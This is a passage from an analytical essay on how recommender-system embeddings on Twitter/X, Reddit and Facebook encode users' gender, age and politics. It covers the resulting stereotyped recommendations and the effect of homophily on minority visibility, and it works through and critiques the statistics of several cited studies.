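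This is stronger evidence than the 0.798 for individual users, because Pew's respondents reported their own politics and the method needed no labelled examples. But it concerns outlets, and both rankings measure their audiences, so an outlet with a conservative audience could still have fairly neutral reporting.

Obama and Trump are also awkward choices as poles because they differ in ethnicity and in how they became famous, as well as in party. In a sample where Black users mostly vote Democratic, a direction drawn from one to the other could reflect ethnicity as well as politics and still rank news outlets well.

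### The same idea on Reddit

Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, chose their poles more carefully. They used 5.1 billion comments from Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums, to learn a vector of 150 numbers for each of the 10,006 largest forums. Two forums were placed close together if the same people commented in both. The method used no follow links or labels for individual people.

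To find a gender direction, Waller and Anderson took two forums that differ in gender but are otherwise alike, AskMen and AskWomen, and subtracted one vector from the other. A program then found nine more pairs of similar forums that differed in nearly the same way, and the researchers averaged all ten differences. For age, they started with forums for teenagers and for adults, and for politics, with forums for Democrats and for conservatives. They could then score any forum by how far it lies along each direction.

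The scores agree with outside evidence. The gender scores of forums for occupations, such as pharmacy and carpentry, correlate at 0.89 with the share of men and women in those jobs in a national survey. Forums that state a party allegiance fall on the expected side of the political scale (a correlation of 0.92), and university forums score much younger than the forums for the cities around them. The weakest correlation, 0.39, is between the political scores of city forums and the cities' votes in the 2016 presidential election. This is unsurprising because the people who comment in a city's forum aren't a random sample of its voters.

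Waller and Anderson chose Reddit partly because it had very little personalised recommendation in the years they studied. Their result therefore suggests that people sort themselves by gender, age and politics even with little such recommendation. Twitter's follow network partly reflects earlier recommendations, because its "Who to follow" panel reportedly accounted for more than an eighth of all follow links.

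Waller and Anderson also found that their directions were correlated. Of the most left-wing forums, 44% leaned feminine and 1.4% masculine, whereas 2.9% of the most right-wing ones leaned feminine and 23% masculine. American voters show the same gender divide, but it is much smaller. Right-wing forums on Reddit also skewed young (r = −0.37 between being right-wing and being older), whereas in the 2016 election voters under 30 favoured Clinton by 58% to 28% and those over 65 favoured Trump. A recommender trained on Reddit would therefore tend to place right-wing users near young ones, the opposite of the pattern among American voters.

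The researchers warn that the scores measure social associations and do not identify the people in a forum. LesbianGamers, for example, is a forum about video games that has little to do with politics, but it lies well towards the left-wing pole because its members also comment in left-wing forums.

### Reconstructing X's vectors from its suggestions

SocialVec and the Reddit vectors come from research projects. X keeps its own vectors secret, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, tried to infer them from X's suggestions.

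Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recruited volunteers in France, who installed a browser plug-in that recorded every "Who to follow" suggestion they saw. Between January 2023 and May 2024, it collected 2,549,008 suggestions, many of them repeats, made to 682 people. The researchers kept the accounts that X had suggested to at least two volunteers and added the volunteers themselves, for a total of 26,509 users. The median account had 7,987 followers, and nearly a third had the blue tick that Twitter then gave to public figures and journalists, so these are not typical users.

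Bouchaud and Ramaciotti assumed that X was using the TwHIN design that Twitter's engineers had published, with 256 numbers per user. They then searched for the positions that best explained two kinds of link, namely which accounts X had suggested to whom and which accounts followed which. The search minimised a weighted combination of the errors on each:

L = α L_suggestions + (1 − α) L_follows

The reconstruction worked best with α at 0.626. On held-out suggestions, it distinguished accounts X had suggested from friends of friends that X had not with an AUC of 0.700. This makes it a real but rough approximation, which gets three comparisons in ten wrong. Simple rules, such as always picking the friend of a friend with the most followers, scored below 0.5.

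The next step was to look for directions that match personal attributes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used canonical correlation analysis, which works here like a probe for attributes that vary by degree. It finds the direction w along which users' positions have the highest possible correlation with a given attribute. These were the correlations:

| Attribute | Source of the attribute | Correlation |
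|---|---|---|
| Left–right position | Follows of members of parliament | 0.887 |
| Anti-elite attitudes | Follows of members of parliament | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | Topics of recent posts | 0.848 |
| Popularity | Number of followers | 0.730 |
| Age | Estimate from photo, name and profile text | 0.562 |
| Gender | Estimate from photo, name and profile text | 0.384 |

The share of variation accounted for, which is the square of the correlation, is 79% for left–right position, 32% for age and 15% for gender. Because the method can adjust 256 numbers, it finds some correlation even in noise. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti shuffled the left–right scores among users, only 1% of the shuffles gave a correlation above 0.194, far below the 0.887 for the real scores.

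The low figure for gender is a correlation and SocialVec's 0.890 is an AUC, so they can't be compared directly. The French study also took its gender scores from M3, a program that guesses gender from pictures and profiles and makes mistakes. And prominent accounts may differ less by gender in whom they follow than ordinary users do.

### Follow links on both sides

A more serious problem with the 0.887 correlation is that the left–right scores and the reconstructed embedding both use follow links. If they contain the same information, part of the correlation comes from that overlap.

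Vendeville, Royo-Letelier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the political landscape from data traces*, explain how researchers produce scores of this kind. They collected the followers of 883 French members of parliament and kept the nearly one million users who followed at least three of them. They then used a model like Barberá's, but with several dimensions, to position users and politicians so that users are close to the politicians they follow. To label these dimensions, they averaged the positions of each party's politicians and found the transformation that best matched these averages to political scientists' ratings of the parties, from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right).

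That procedure doesn't use what people write, so profile texts can serve as an independent check. Human annotators and a language model labelled the profiles of users who described themselves as, for example, left-wing or right-wing, or for or against the European Union. The share of self-described left-wingers rose steadily towards the left end of the scale, and Vendeville and colleagues found similar patterns for the other dimensions. So the scores measure politics, at least for people who follow several politicians. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used similar scores, which covered 8,249 of their 26,509 users.

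It is unclear how much of the reconstructed embedding comes from X's suggestions. The 63% weight that α gives suggestions applies per link, so a single suggestion counts 1.67 times as much as a single follow. But the formula adds up the errors over all links of each kind, and there were 4,441,670 follow links and only 110,164 suggestion links. The follows together therefore carry about 24 times the weight of the suggestions. By that count, about 96% of the reconstruction is based on follow links. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that it is "largely informed by the follower network structure".

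The robustness checks don't remove the doubt. Training on suggestions alone or follows alone gave an AUC below 0.65, compared with 0.756 for the combination, which favours using both kinds of link. However, the validation data seem to have contained both kinds in the original proportions, so the model trained on suggestions alone would have been evaluated mostly on follow links, which were absent from its training data. The left–right correlation for that run would settle the matter, but the article doesn't report it.

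Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also retrained the embedding with different weights or data and compared each result with the original. Repeating the training without changes reproduced 85% of the variation in users' positions, after the two embeddings were scaled and rotated to fit each other. The figure was 78% with α at 0.876, though that setting still gives the follow links about 85% of the weight. It was 80% when they deleted more than a third of the follow links, and between 55% and 65% when they used only men, only over-35s or only left-leaning volunteers. These runs show that the reconstruction is fairly stable, but not that it resembles X's real vectors.

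When they joined, the volunteers could state their gender and age group and place themselves on an 11-point political scale. The article reports that M3's estimates agreed well with their answers on gender (an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect) and age (0.82). It gives no equivalent figure for left–right position.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reply that the circularity doesn't matter much for their main claim. X's recommender also learned from follow links, along with likes, shares and clicks. If follow links alone are enough for a system of this design to learn people's politics, the full system can learn them too. I think this argument makes it very likely that X's vectors contained political positions, but it doesn't show how strongly. The best evidence in the study that X's suggestions depended on those positions is that the embedding became worse at predicting the real suggestions once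 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti removed the left–right information from it.

A later experiment avoids using follow links on both sides of the comparison. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a simple recommender on the content that nearly 40,000 X users had shared, without any follow links. Its map still arranged users from the political left to the right. This was a simulation with real data, not a test of X's own system, but the result matters more now that X builds its vectors mainly from engagement.

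The strength of the effect could matter in court. The European Union's data protection law forbids companies from processing data that reveal political opinions unless the person consents or another exception applies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that regulators will have to decide whether an unlabelled direction in a vector counts as such data. If it does, many recommenders may be illegal. If it doesn't, a company could find the direction and use it to target people by their politics.

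### Right angles and related people

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also claim that the directions for different attributes are nearly at right angles to each other. The largest cosine similarity between any two directions was 0.304, for age and interest in news, and it was the only one that was statistically significant. They conclude that X's recommender stores left–right position largely separately from age and gender.

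Two directions can be at right angles even when people's positions along them are closely related. For example, suppose three users are at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The horizontal and vertical directions have a cosine of 0, but users further to the right are also higher up, so the correlation between the two positions is 1. Small cosines are also expected by chance in a space with 256 dimensions, where random directions typically have cosines within about 0.06 of zero.

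Users' positions along these directions matter more for recommendations because they determine which users end up near each other, but the positions are less clearly separate. Positions on the age direction have a correlation of 0.620 with those on the news direction and −0.524 with those on the anti-elite direction. Left–right position is more separate from age and gender, with correlations of 0.172 and −0.275 respectively.

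Most of these figures are well above the correlations between the attributes themselves, as measured from profiles, posts and follows:

| Pair | Between attributes | Between positions | Rough expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and interest in news | 0.339 | 0.620 | 0.71 |
| Age and anti-elite attitudes | −0.263 | −0.524 | −0.54 |
| Left–right and age | 0.128 | 0.172 | 0.26 |
| Left–right and gender | −0.079 | −0.275 | −0.23 |

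The last column is my own calculation, and it suggests why this happens. The position on the age direction is an estimate of age from the embedding, and it misses whatever the embedding doesn't capture. If the missing parts of two attributes are unrelated to each other, the correlation between the estimates should be

r(positions) ≈ r(attributes) / (R₁ R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the correlations of the two estimates with the real attributes. For age and news that is 0.339 / (0.562 × 0.848), or 0.71. The match with the observed figures is rough, partly because the study mixes two types of correlation and has political scores for only a third of the users, but the overall pattern fits.

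Some of the increase is harmless, because M3's errors about people's ages weaken the correlations in the second column, and the embedding may average those errors out. The rest occurs because the embedding loses individual variation. If an older user ignores the news but nothing in their links sets them apart, the embedding will place them among older users who follow the news closely.

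## How a shared pattern becomes a stereotyped recommendation

If an embedding places an older user who ignores the news among older users who follow it closely, this affects that user only when a program uses the position to choose something. With SocialVec's vectors, the program chooses in one step, by ranking the candidates by their cosine similarity to the user. This step does not refer to age, gender or party, so any stereotype in the resulting list must come from the positions.

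Lotan and colleagues tested how well such lists match the accounts people follow. They chose 14 categories, including musicians, politicians, sports teams and car makers, and took about 20 of the most popular Twitter accounts in each. For each account, they sampled 50 American users who followed it, or about 1,000 users per category. Before ranking the musicians for a user, they removed all the candidate musicians from the user's average, so that the ranking did not rely on the follows it was supposed to predict.

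They scored each list by its average precision. Suppose a user follows two of five candidates, and the program ranks those two first and fourth. One out of one account is correct at the first rank, and two out of four are correct by the fourth, so the average precision is the mean of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75. A perfect order scores 1. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all users.

| Category | Random order | Popularity | Vectors, all other follows | Vectors, other 13 categories only |
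|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV shows | 0.31 | 0.365 | 0.635 | 0.551 |
| Musical artists | 0.46 | 0.520 | 0.633 | 0.591 |
| Politicians | 0.62 | 0.720 | 0.777 | 0.755 |
| Sports teams | 0.32 | 0.349 | 0.510 | 0.385 |
| Films | 0.20 | 0.221 | 0.399 | 0.241 |
| Fashion | 0.25 | 0.372 | 0.447 | 0.373 |
| Food chains | 0.36 | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.481 |
| Car makers | 0.38 | 0.472 | 0.437 | 0.434 |
| All 14 categories | 0.38 | 0.468 | 0.571 | 0.522 |

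The random-order column is an estimate based on how many candidates the average user follows. It is high for politicians because the average user in that test followed 11 of them, so even a shuffled list has plenty of correct answers near the top. The popularity column shows the results when every user gets the same list, ordered by number of followers.

The vectors beat popularity in 13 of the 14 categories and did worse only for car makers. But the score of 0.571 partly reflects follows within the same domain, because a user's other musicians stayed in the average when the program ranked the 20 candidates. In the stricter test in the last column, the program used only the accounts the user followed in the other 13 lists, about 40 on average, and the overall score fell to 0.522.

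The largest gains in the strict test were for TV shows, TV hosts and TV stations. These lists are closely related, so it is easy to predict, for example, that a follower of Fox News also follows Fox & Friends. For fashion, food chains and car makers, where the program had to predict what people buy from what they watch and listen to, the vectors did no better than popularity or slightly worse.

### What similarity leaves out

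Lotan and colleagues suggest that car makers and food chains are harder because fewer people follow them. Another likely reason is that cosine similarity largely ignores popularity. The probability that a user u follows an account j depends on two things:

log P(j | u) = log P(j) + PMI(j, u)

The first term is the account's overall popularity, and the second is how much more likely this kind of user is to follow it than users in general. Training fits SocialVec's vectors to pointwise mutual information (PMI), so ranking accounts by cosine similarity roughly follows the second term and leaves out the first.

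Suppose 40% of all users follow one singer, compared with 44% of users similar to ours, while 2% of all users follow a second singer, compared with 8% of similar users. The ratios are 1.1 and 4, so a ranking by similarity puts the second singer first, although our user is 5.5 times as likely to follow the first singer. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, and it also occurs in Bordalo and colleagues' model of stereotypes.

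Similarity still beat popularity on average, so what sets users apart is clearly informative. But the sampling put the popularity ranking at a disadvantage. Lotan and colleagues took 50 followers of each account, so White Castle's audience counted as much as McDonald's. The gap would probably be smaller in a random sample of users. A recommender can also add the missing term back, which would make its lists less stereotyped in this sense without removing any information about gender or party.

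### Profiles drawn from the same vectors

To show why the rankings work, Lotan and colleagues compared the followers of different accounts. Almost 90% of the followers of Chuck Schumer, Bernie Sanders or Nancy Pelosi were identified as Democrats, and Sanders's followers were somewhat younger and less likely to have a degree. Ron DeSantis's followers were mostly Republican, mostly men, and whiter than the other politicians' followers. Among TV programmes, SportsCenter had the highest share of men, and *60 Minutes* had many viewers over 25 with degrees.

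None of these users had stated their party or gender, and no crowd worker had labelled them. The researchers predicted the traits by running SocialVec's probes on the users' vectors, which makes the demonstration partly circular. The probe and the ranking both rely on where a user lies in the vector space, so the same position can produce both "Republican" and "follows DeSantis", even if the user is a Democrat who follows Republicans to monitor them. The profiles therefore show an encoded association between these traits and these accounts, but not how often the predicted traits are correct. The list of politicians is also of little use for finding mistakes about Republicans, because DeSantis is the only Republican among the 18 names that the paper prints.

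### Distinctive accounts and typical followers

Lotan and Minkov's list of distinctive accounts avoids this circular reasoning because it is based on the crowd workers' labels. The 53% for Chick-fil-A comes from multiplying the group's share of the sample by 2 to the power of the PMI, and the same calculation works for the other accounts on the list.

| Account | Distinctive of | PMI | Group's share of the sample | Group's share of the account's followers |
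|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chick-fil-A | Republicans | 1.15 | 24% | 53% |
| Bryson Tiller, a rapper | Democrats | 0.35 | 76% | 97% |
| The New Yorker | People with a degree | 1.30 | 33% | 81% |
| 21 Savage, a rapper | People without a degree | 0.45 | 67% | 92% |
| Ian Rapoport, a sports writer | Men | 1.04 | 44% | 90% |
| Chelsea DeBoer, a reality TV star | Women | 0.81 | 56% | 98% |

Chick-fil-A's score is more than three times Bryson Tiller's, yet a guess about a follower's party is far more likely to be right for Tiller. This happens because the highest possible score depends on the size of the group. An account that only Democrats followed would score log₂(1/0.76), or 0.40, while an account that only Republicans followed would score 2.06. The scores therefore exaggerate how much we learn about members of small groups.

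Coffee is a cleaner example because the survey behind it gives figures for guessing both politics from drinks and drinks from politics. Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, asked about 1,000 American coffee drinkers what they would order in a coffee shop. In the survey, 16% of liberals and 9% of conservatives chose lattes, and most people in both groups preferred regular coffee. Among equal numbers of liberal and conservative coffee drinkers, 64% of those who choose a latte would be liberals. But guessing that a liberal would choose a latte would be wrong 84% of the time. A recommender usually has to make this second, less reliable kind of guess, from what kind of person someone is to what that person wants.

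### When the link runs only through the group

In the invented population from the discussion of training, 16.4% of the people who follow A also follow B, but only 2% of the women among them do. A program that recommends B to all 200 followers of A will please, on average, 32.4 of the 180 men and 0.4 of the 20 women.

This is a clear case of stereotyping. Within each gender, people are equally likely to follow B whether or not they follow A, so the program can only be using the fact that A's followers are mostly men.

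More evidence can correct the prediction about the woman. Suppose she also follows C, the account that appeals to women as strongly as A does to men. A and C cancel out, so the best estimate is that she is as likely to be a man as a woman, and her predicted chance of following B falls from 16.4% to 10%. With another account like C, it falls to 3.6%. A long follow list therefore protects many people who are unusual in one respect. New users who have named only a handful of favourites are most at risk of a stereotyped recommendation, and Lotan and colleagues recommend their method for this situation. They found that 10 randomly chosen accounts per user were enough to reach 93% of the full score.

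The example also suggests testing real data for whether women who follow A are more likely than other women to follow B. If they are, the link is evidence about the individual, perhaps because A and B cover the same sport. If they are not, A was a proxy for gender.

Ruch, Zhang and Macy (2022), in *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook*, ran a test of this kind on politics. Their 2017 data gave the number of users with each interest whom Facebook labeled liberal, conservative, Black, Hispanic and so on. They scored 14,579 interests from −1 (only liberal followers) to +1 (only conservative ones). As expected, the conservative end included "Stop Illegal Immigration" and the radio host Rush Limbaugh. The most liberal interests were Black entertainers such as the rappers Dej Loaf and Rasheeda, both at about −0.98.

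To adjust for ethnicity, they compared an interest's followers in each group g with that group's usual politics:

adjusted score = Σ_g P(g | interest) × [ P(conservative | g, interest) − P(conservative | g) ]

A singer's followers might be 90% Black and 10% white. If conservatives are 10% of the Black followers and 50% of the white ones, the same as in each group generally, then 14% of all the followers are conservative, which gives an unadjusted score of −0.72. The adjusted score is 0 because the followers are no more liberal than other people of the same ethnicity.

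After this adjustment for ethnicity, no Black entertainers remained among the most liberal interests. Planned Parenthood, the Democratic congressman Adam Schiff, the comedian John Oliver and an electric concept car replaced them. Adjusting for education, age, gender or income didn't have this effect. The abstract also reports that political differences shrank by 27.36%, but that figure can't be relied on. It matches a statistic in the results, 0.2736, that measures the largest gap between two distributions, not how far the scores moved. The adjusted formula also leaves out the original's multiplication by two, so it halves every score even where ethnicity makes no difference. Halving doesn't change the order of the scores, so the change in the top interests is still valid.

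SocialVec probably has the same problem. Its five most distinctive accounts for Democrats are the rappers Bryson Tiller and Kevin Gates, two television personalities and a comedian. All five are Black, and none is a politician. Rasheeda is also among the accounts most distinctive of Black users. If a program ranks Bernie Sanders higher for someone who follows Kevin Gates, it is most likely associating Gates with Black users and Black users with Democrats. The recommendation would be a poor guess for a white conservative who likes rap, and it would treat a Black conservative's taste in music as a political opinion.

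### Two tastes that one vector cannot hold

In the cases so far, more information about a person has fixed the problem, but Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) describe a case where it doesn't in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*. They studied recommenders that give each user and each item one vector and rank items by the product of the two. They call a set of K items jointly accessible if those items are the top K for some possible user vector.

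A two-dimensional map could place an opera house at (0, 1), a monster-truck show at (0, −1), a bakery at (1, 0) and a gym at (−1, 0). For a user at (x, y), these items score y, −y, x and −x respectively. Any one of them can come first, but the opera house and the monster-truck show can never be the top two. When one of them has a positive score, the other has a negative one, and either the bakery or the gym scores at least zero and so ranks above it.

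Guo and colleagues prove a general condition for joint accessibility. If we add up the vectors in each possible set of K items, plot the sums as points, and stretch a rubber band around them, a set is jointly accessible exactly when its point is at a corner of the band. This is because a set's total score is the product of the user's vector and the set's sum, and that product can be uniquely highest at a corner but never at a point inside. Here the four pairs of neighbours, such as the opera house and the bakery, have sums at the corners of a square, while the opera house and the monster trucks add up to (0, 0), in the middle.

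Training places items far apart when few people like both, which disadvantages people who combine tastes that rarely go together. Guo and colleagues simulated this with five topics, placing one far from the others. Minority users, 20% of the population, liked this minority topic and one of the majority topics equally. A system with perfect knowledge of their tastes would have drawn about 45% of their recommendations from the minority topic. The trained system drew more than 99% from it and never recommended such a user one item from each of the two topics they liked.

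The researchers built that population to show the problem, so 99% is not an estimate for any real service. Using real film ratings from the website MovieLens, they recorded the top two of the 400 most popular films for each of about 70,000 users. Only 8.1% of the possible pairs appeared. Some of that must reflect what people actually like, and there is no perfect recommender for comparison.

SocialVec's averaging makes this worse. Suppose a user follows three accounts at the opera house's position and two at the monster trucks'. The average is (0, 0.2). Because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, this user gets the same ranking as somebody who follows only opera, with monster trucks in last place, even though two fifths of the accounts the user follows are at the monster trucks' position.

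More dimensions allow more orderings of the candidates. In a space of 100 dimensions, 20 candidates can in principle appear in any order for some user vector, as long as no candidate's vector is a linear combination of the others. But Guo and colleagues found that extra dimensions hardly helped in practice, because standard training didn't find suitable user vectors, although they usually existed. They propose giving each user several vectors and scoring each item by the one that fits it best. A user with one vector near the opera house and another near the monster trucks would then get both at the top of the list. They prove that K vectors per user are enough to make any K items accessible together, provided that each item can be recommended on its own.

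### Reading a tweet by looking at its author

A wrong guess about opera does little harm, but the same vectors can also influence how a program interprets what somebody has written. *Towards Author-informed NLP* (Pendzel and Minkov, 2025) used SocialVec for stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes something. Knowing who wrote "I so love Biden" would help to tell whether it is sincere or sarcastic.

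Pendzel and Minkov trained the language model BERT to classify tweets by stance, then added each tweet author's SocialVec vector to the input for the final decision. They measured the results by macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the two stances and is 1 when every answer is correct.

| Topic | Tweet only | Author's follows only | Tweet and follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccination | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
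| Hillary Clinton | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Feminism | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Joe Biden | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Bernie Sanders | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Adding information about the author to the tweet improved the program's results on every topic. The middle column is more troubling, since the program did better on three of the five topics with only the author information than with only the tweet. On Biden, the author information alone even gave better results than the two combined. The scores for Clinton and feminism are rough because those tests used only about 50 tweets each, while the Biden test used about 330.

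The stances also correlated with demographic traits, which Pendzel and Minkov inferred with the SocialVec probes. Among users who described themselves as vegetarian or vegan, the probes classified 72% as women and 96% as liberals, compared with 43% and 71% of random users. Of the people who tweeted in support of Biden, 81% were classified as Democrats, compared with 52% of his critics. Because the traits come from the probes, these figures have the same circularity as the music and politics rankings. Pendzel and Minkov also caution that the way the datasets were collected may have distorted the figures.

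In the data, 52% of Biden's critics resembled Democrats. A program that relies on which accounts people follow is most likely to misread these critics' tweets, and it can misread more of them even as its overall score rises. Pendzel and Minkov warn that such methods could lead to "stereotypical NLP" (natural language processing). They also found that author vectors improved the detection of uncivil political tweets, mainly by catching more of them. A program using these vectors could flag one person's tweet but not an identical tweet from someone else, because the two follow different accounts.

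### Is lifestyle really so political?

This matters more if ordinary tastes are closely tied to politics. DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) found 14,436 statistically significant links between politics and lifestyle in four decades of the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey. For instance, liberals liked reggae more and were more likely to read horoscopes, while conservatives preferred gospel and country music. Demographic traits left much of this unexplained. The researchers also simulated people who interacted mostly with those who resembled them and adopted some of their opinions. Tiny initial differences grew into broad divisions, even across opinions with no intrinsic connection.

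Praet, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *What's Not to Like?*, reached a much less alarming conclusion, finding that liberals and conservatives differed far less in the lifestyle pages they liked than in the political ones. They linked the Facebook likes of 1,230 Americans to their answers about their ideology in 2016. The distributions for liberals and conservatives overlapped by 0.15 for political pages and 0.75 for lifestyle pages, where 1 would mean that they were identical. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly a page's audience leaned one way, political pages averaged 0.22, music 0.06, and food and cars 0.04.

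They also report that 97% of liberals and 97% of conservatives had at least some "opposite-leaning" lifestyle pages among their likes, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because a perfectly neutral page counts as opposite-leaning for both groups. On a scale where 0.5 is the centre, the label covered pages to the right of Amazon (0.49) for liberals and pages to the left of NIVEA (0.52) for conservatives.

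The two findings are compatible because a big survey can detect thousands of differences as small as the one for lattes. Praet and colleagues also single out exceptions, two of which are among SocialVec's five most distinctive accounts for Republicans. Chick-fil-A's audience was four times as lopsided as the average food page's, after a national controversy over its owner's opposition to same-sex marriage, and the American football player Tim Tebow had a clearly conservative following. A list of the most distinctive accounts necessarily consists of exceptions, so it is a bad guide to how political restaurants or athletes are in general.

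People are not very good at this kind of guess either. Ruch and colleagues mention a *New York Times* quiz in which readers looked at photographs of open refrigerators and guessed whether the owners supported Trump or Biden. After 4.3 million guesses, readers had been right 52% of the time.

The brands people follow may have become more politically divided since 2016. In *Polarized America*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2023) tracked the brands followed by 176,386 Twitter users who followed one of the two parties' accounts. In the two years after Trump's first election, Democrats added an average of 4.96 brands with a Democratic-leaning audience and 2.15 with a Republican-leaning one, while Republicans added about the same number of each. The researchers found a similar trend in surveys and shop sales, but describe the overall effect as "not large in magnitude". People who follow a political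 party on Twitter are also more interested in politics than most people.

A program can make a confident guess by combining many weak links. Suppose 20 accounts on a user's list are each only 1.2 times as popular with Republicans as with Democrats. If the links were independent, they would multiply the odds that the user is a Republican by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and raise the probability from 24% to 92%. Real follows overlap a lot, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, the calculation shows why a vector can reveal a user's party even if hardly any single restaurant or singer does.

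### The case for guessing anyway

A recommender that doesn't guess a new user's tastes still has to show something, and the obvious choice is what most people like. This is also biased, because the most popular accounts reflect the tastes of the largest groups. For a Black user in a mostly white country, or an opera lover almost anywhere, a list based on similar users may well be less insulting. That list also starts from accounts the user chose, and the user can add others. A wrong guess, such as an unwanted country singer, takes only a second or two to scroll past.

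I would accept that argument for singers, but the evidence for it is averaged over users. Suppose the alternative to recommending B is a popular account that 15% of men and 15% of women follow. Recommending the popular account to A's 200 followers would please 30 of them, while recommending B would please 32.8. But the number of men pleased would rise from 27 to 32.4, while the number of women would fall from 3 to 0.4. Lotan and colleagues' gain over popularity could hide similar losses. Checking would require separate scores for the users whose tastes differ most from those of people with similar follow lists.

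## How recommending accounts and audiences changes which groups are seen

When people act on a recommendation, they change the data used to train the next set of vectors. In the invented population, accounts A and B have nothing in common except mostly male followers, and 32.8 people follow both, compared with 20 expected by chance. Suppose a program suggests B to the other 167 followers of A, and one in ten of the men and one in ten of the women accept. About 49.5 people now follow both accounts, compared with 23.3 expected by chance. The ratio of actual to expected shared followers has risen from 1.64 to 2.12, so the next round of training will put A and B closer together, and B will rank higher for A's followers.

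The new follows also undermine the test for whether A is merely a proxy for gender. Before the suggestions, 2% of women followed B, whether or not they followed A. Afterwards, about 12% of the women who followed A also followed B, while the figure for other women was still 2%. A researcher who saw only the later figures would conclude that A and B share a subject, although the program's suggestions created the link. Lotan and Minkov's follow lists must contain some links that Twitter's "Who to follow" panel created in this way.

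When a system recommends people's accounts, the loop also affects who gains an audience. Most research on this author-side bias uses models of networks with two groups.

### A minority among popular accounts

Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, simulate a network that accounts join one at a time. Each newcomer j links to a fixed number of existing accounts, and picks account i with probability

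P(j links to i) = h_ij k_i / Σ_l h_lj k_l

Here k_i is the number of links that i already has, so popular accounts attract more links. The homophily parameter h_ij equals h if the two accounts belong to the same group and 1 − h if they don't. At h = 0.5, group membership has no effect. At h = 0.8, an account in the newcomer's own group is four times as likely to receive the newcomer's link as an equally popular account in the other group.

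If a minority makes up 20% of the network and h is 0.8, the minority holds 16.2% of all link ends in the long run (each link has two). A minority newcomer gives its own group a weight of 0.8 × 16.2 = 13.0 and the majority a weight of 0.2 × 83.8 = 16.8, so despite the fourfold preference, only 44% of its links go to its own group. A majority newcomer sends 4.6% of its links to the minority. Since four in five newcomers belong to the majority, the minority receives 0.2 × 44% + 0.8 × 4.6%, or about 12%, of the links that newcomers make.

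Solving the paper's equation for other values of h gives these results for the same minority of 20%:

| h | Minority's share of all link ends | Minority's share of newcomers' links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (links only to the other group) | 50% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 62% |
| 0.5 (groups make no difference) | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 15% |
| 1 (links only within the group) | 20% | 20% |

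The minority does worst when homophily is fairly strong, because the majority rarely links to it while its own members still link heavily to popular majority accounts. It recovers under complete separation, because its members can link only to each other.

The gap between the groups is wider among the best-connected accounts. At h = 0.8, once the network has grown a hundredfold since an account joined, the account typically has about six times its original links if it belongs to the minority and about eleven times if it belongs to the majority. The paper's formulas then imply that the minority makes up about 10% of the best-connected tenth of accounts and only about 5% of the best-connected hundredth.

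Karimi and colleagues compared the model with four real networks. In a network of 280,200 scientists linked by joint papers, 22% were women, and homophily was mild (0.57 for women and 0.56 for men). Women's share of the top ranks was slightly below 22%. In a citation network of 1,853 physics papers, where homophily was 0.8 in the smaller field and 1 in the larger, the smaller field made up 37% of the papers but a much smaller share of the top ranks. On a dating site where most contacts were between the groups, the minority was over-represented. The model reproduced most of these rankings fairly well, which supports its account of how links form. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a recommender.

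### The group that keeps more to itself

Using a single h assumes that both groups prefer their own members equally, which real groups seldom do. If the majority's h stays at 0.8 and the minority has no preference, the same equation gives the minority 5% of newcomers' links. The minority's share rises to 12% when its own h is 0.8, and to 22% when it is 0.95, slightly more than its share of the population. A minority can therefore gain followers by following its own members more when the majority prefers its own.

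This seems to contradict Karimi and colleagues, who advise both groups to link across the divide. Their advice would work if the majority also followed it, but the minority can't make that happen. Keeping to one's own group also has drawbacks. In Karimi and colleagues' simulations, news took far longer to cross between the groups once h reached about 0.9. *Stronger together?* (2024) calls it a "homophily trap" when extra ties within a minority reduce its members' opportunities.

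These models treat links as mutual, but follows can go one way. In *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) built a version with one-way links and a separate homophily value for each group. They generated ten networks for every combination of settings, each with 2,000 accounts, about 6,000 links and a minority making up between 10% and 50% of accounts. They ranked the accounts using PageRank, which puts an account high if other high-ranking accounts link to it, and separately using Twitter's Who-to-Follow algorithm.

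They measured two kinds of unfairness. Inequality between individuals is the Gini coefficient of the ranking scores, which is 0 if every account has the same score and close to 1 if a few accounts hold nearly all of the total score. Inequity between groups is the minority's share of the top ranks minus its share of the network, averaged over every cut-off from the top few accounts to the whole list.

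Popularity alone produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.5, but the groups were fairly represented on average. Homophily produced the gap between groups, and the two together raised the Gini coefficient to between 0.7 and 0.9. The majority's homophily was about twice as useful as the minority's for predicting this gap under PageRank. With a minority of 10%, the minority was under-represented on average whenever the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and at least as high as the minority's.

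The minority was over-represented in recommendations when the majority preferred to link to it. When both groups preferred to link to their own members, the minority could reach a fair share only if its preference was stronger than the majority's. Longer lists did not help much, because a group that was under-represented in the top 5% usually remained so until the list covered about 80% of all accounts.

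### Instagram before and after simulated suggestions

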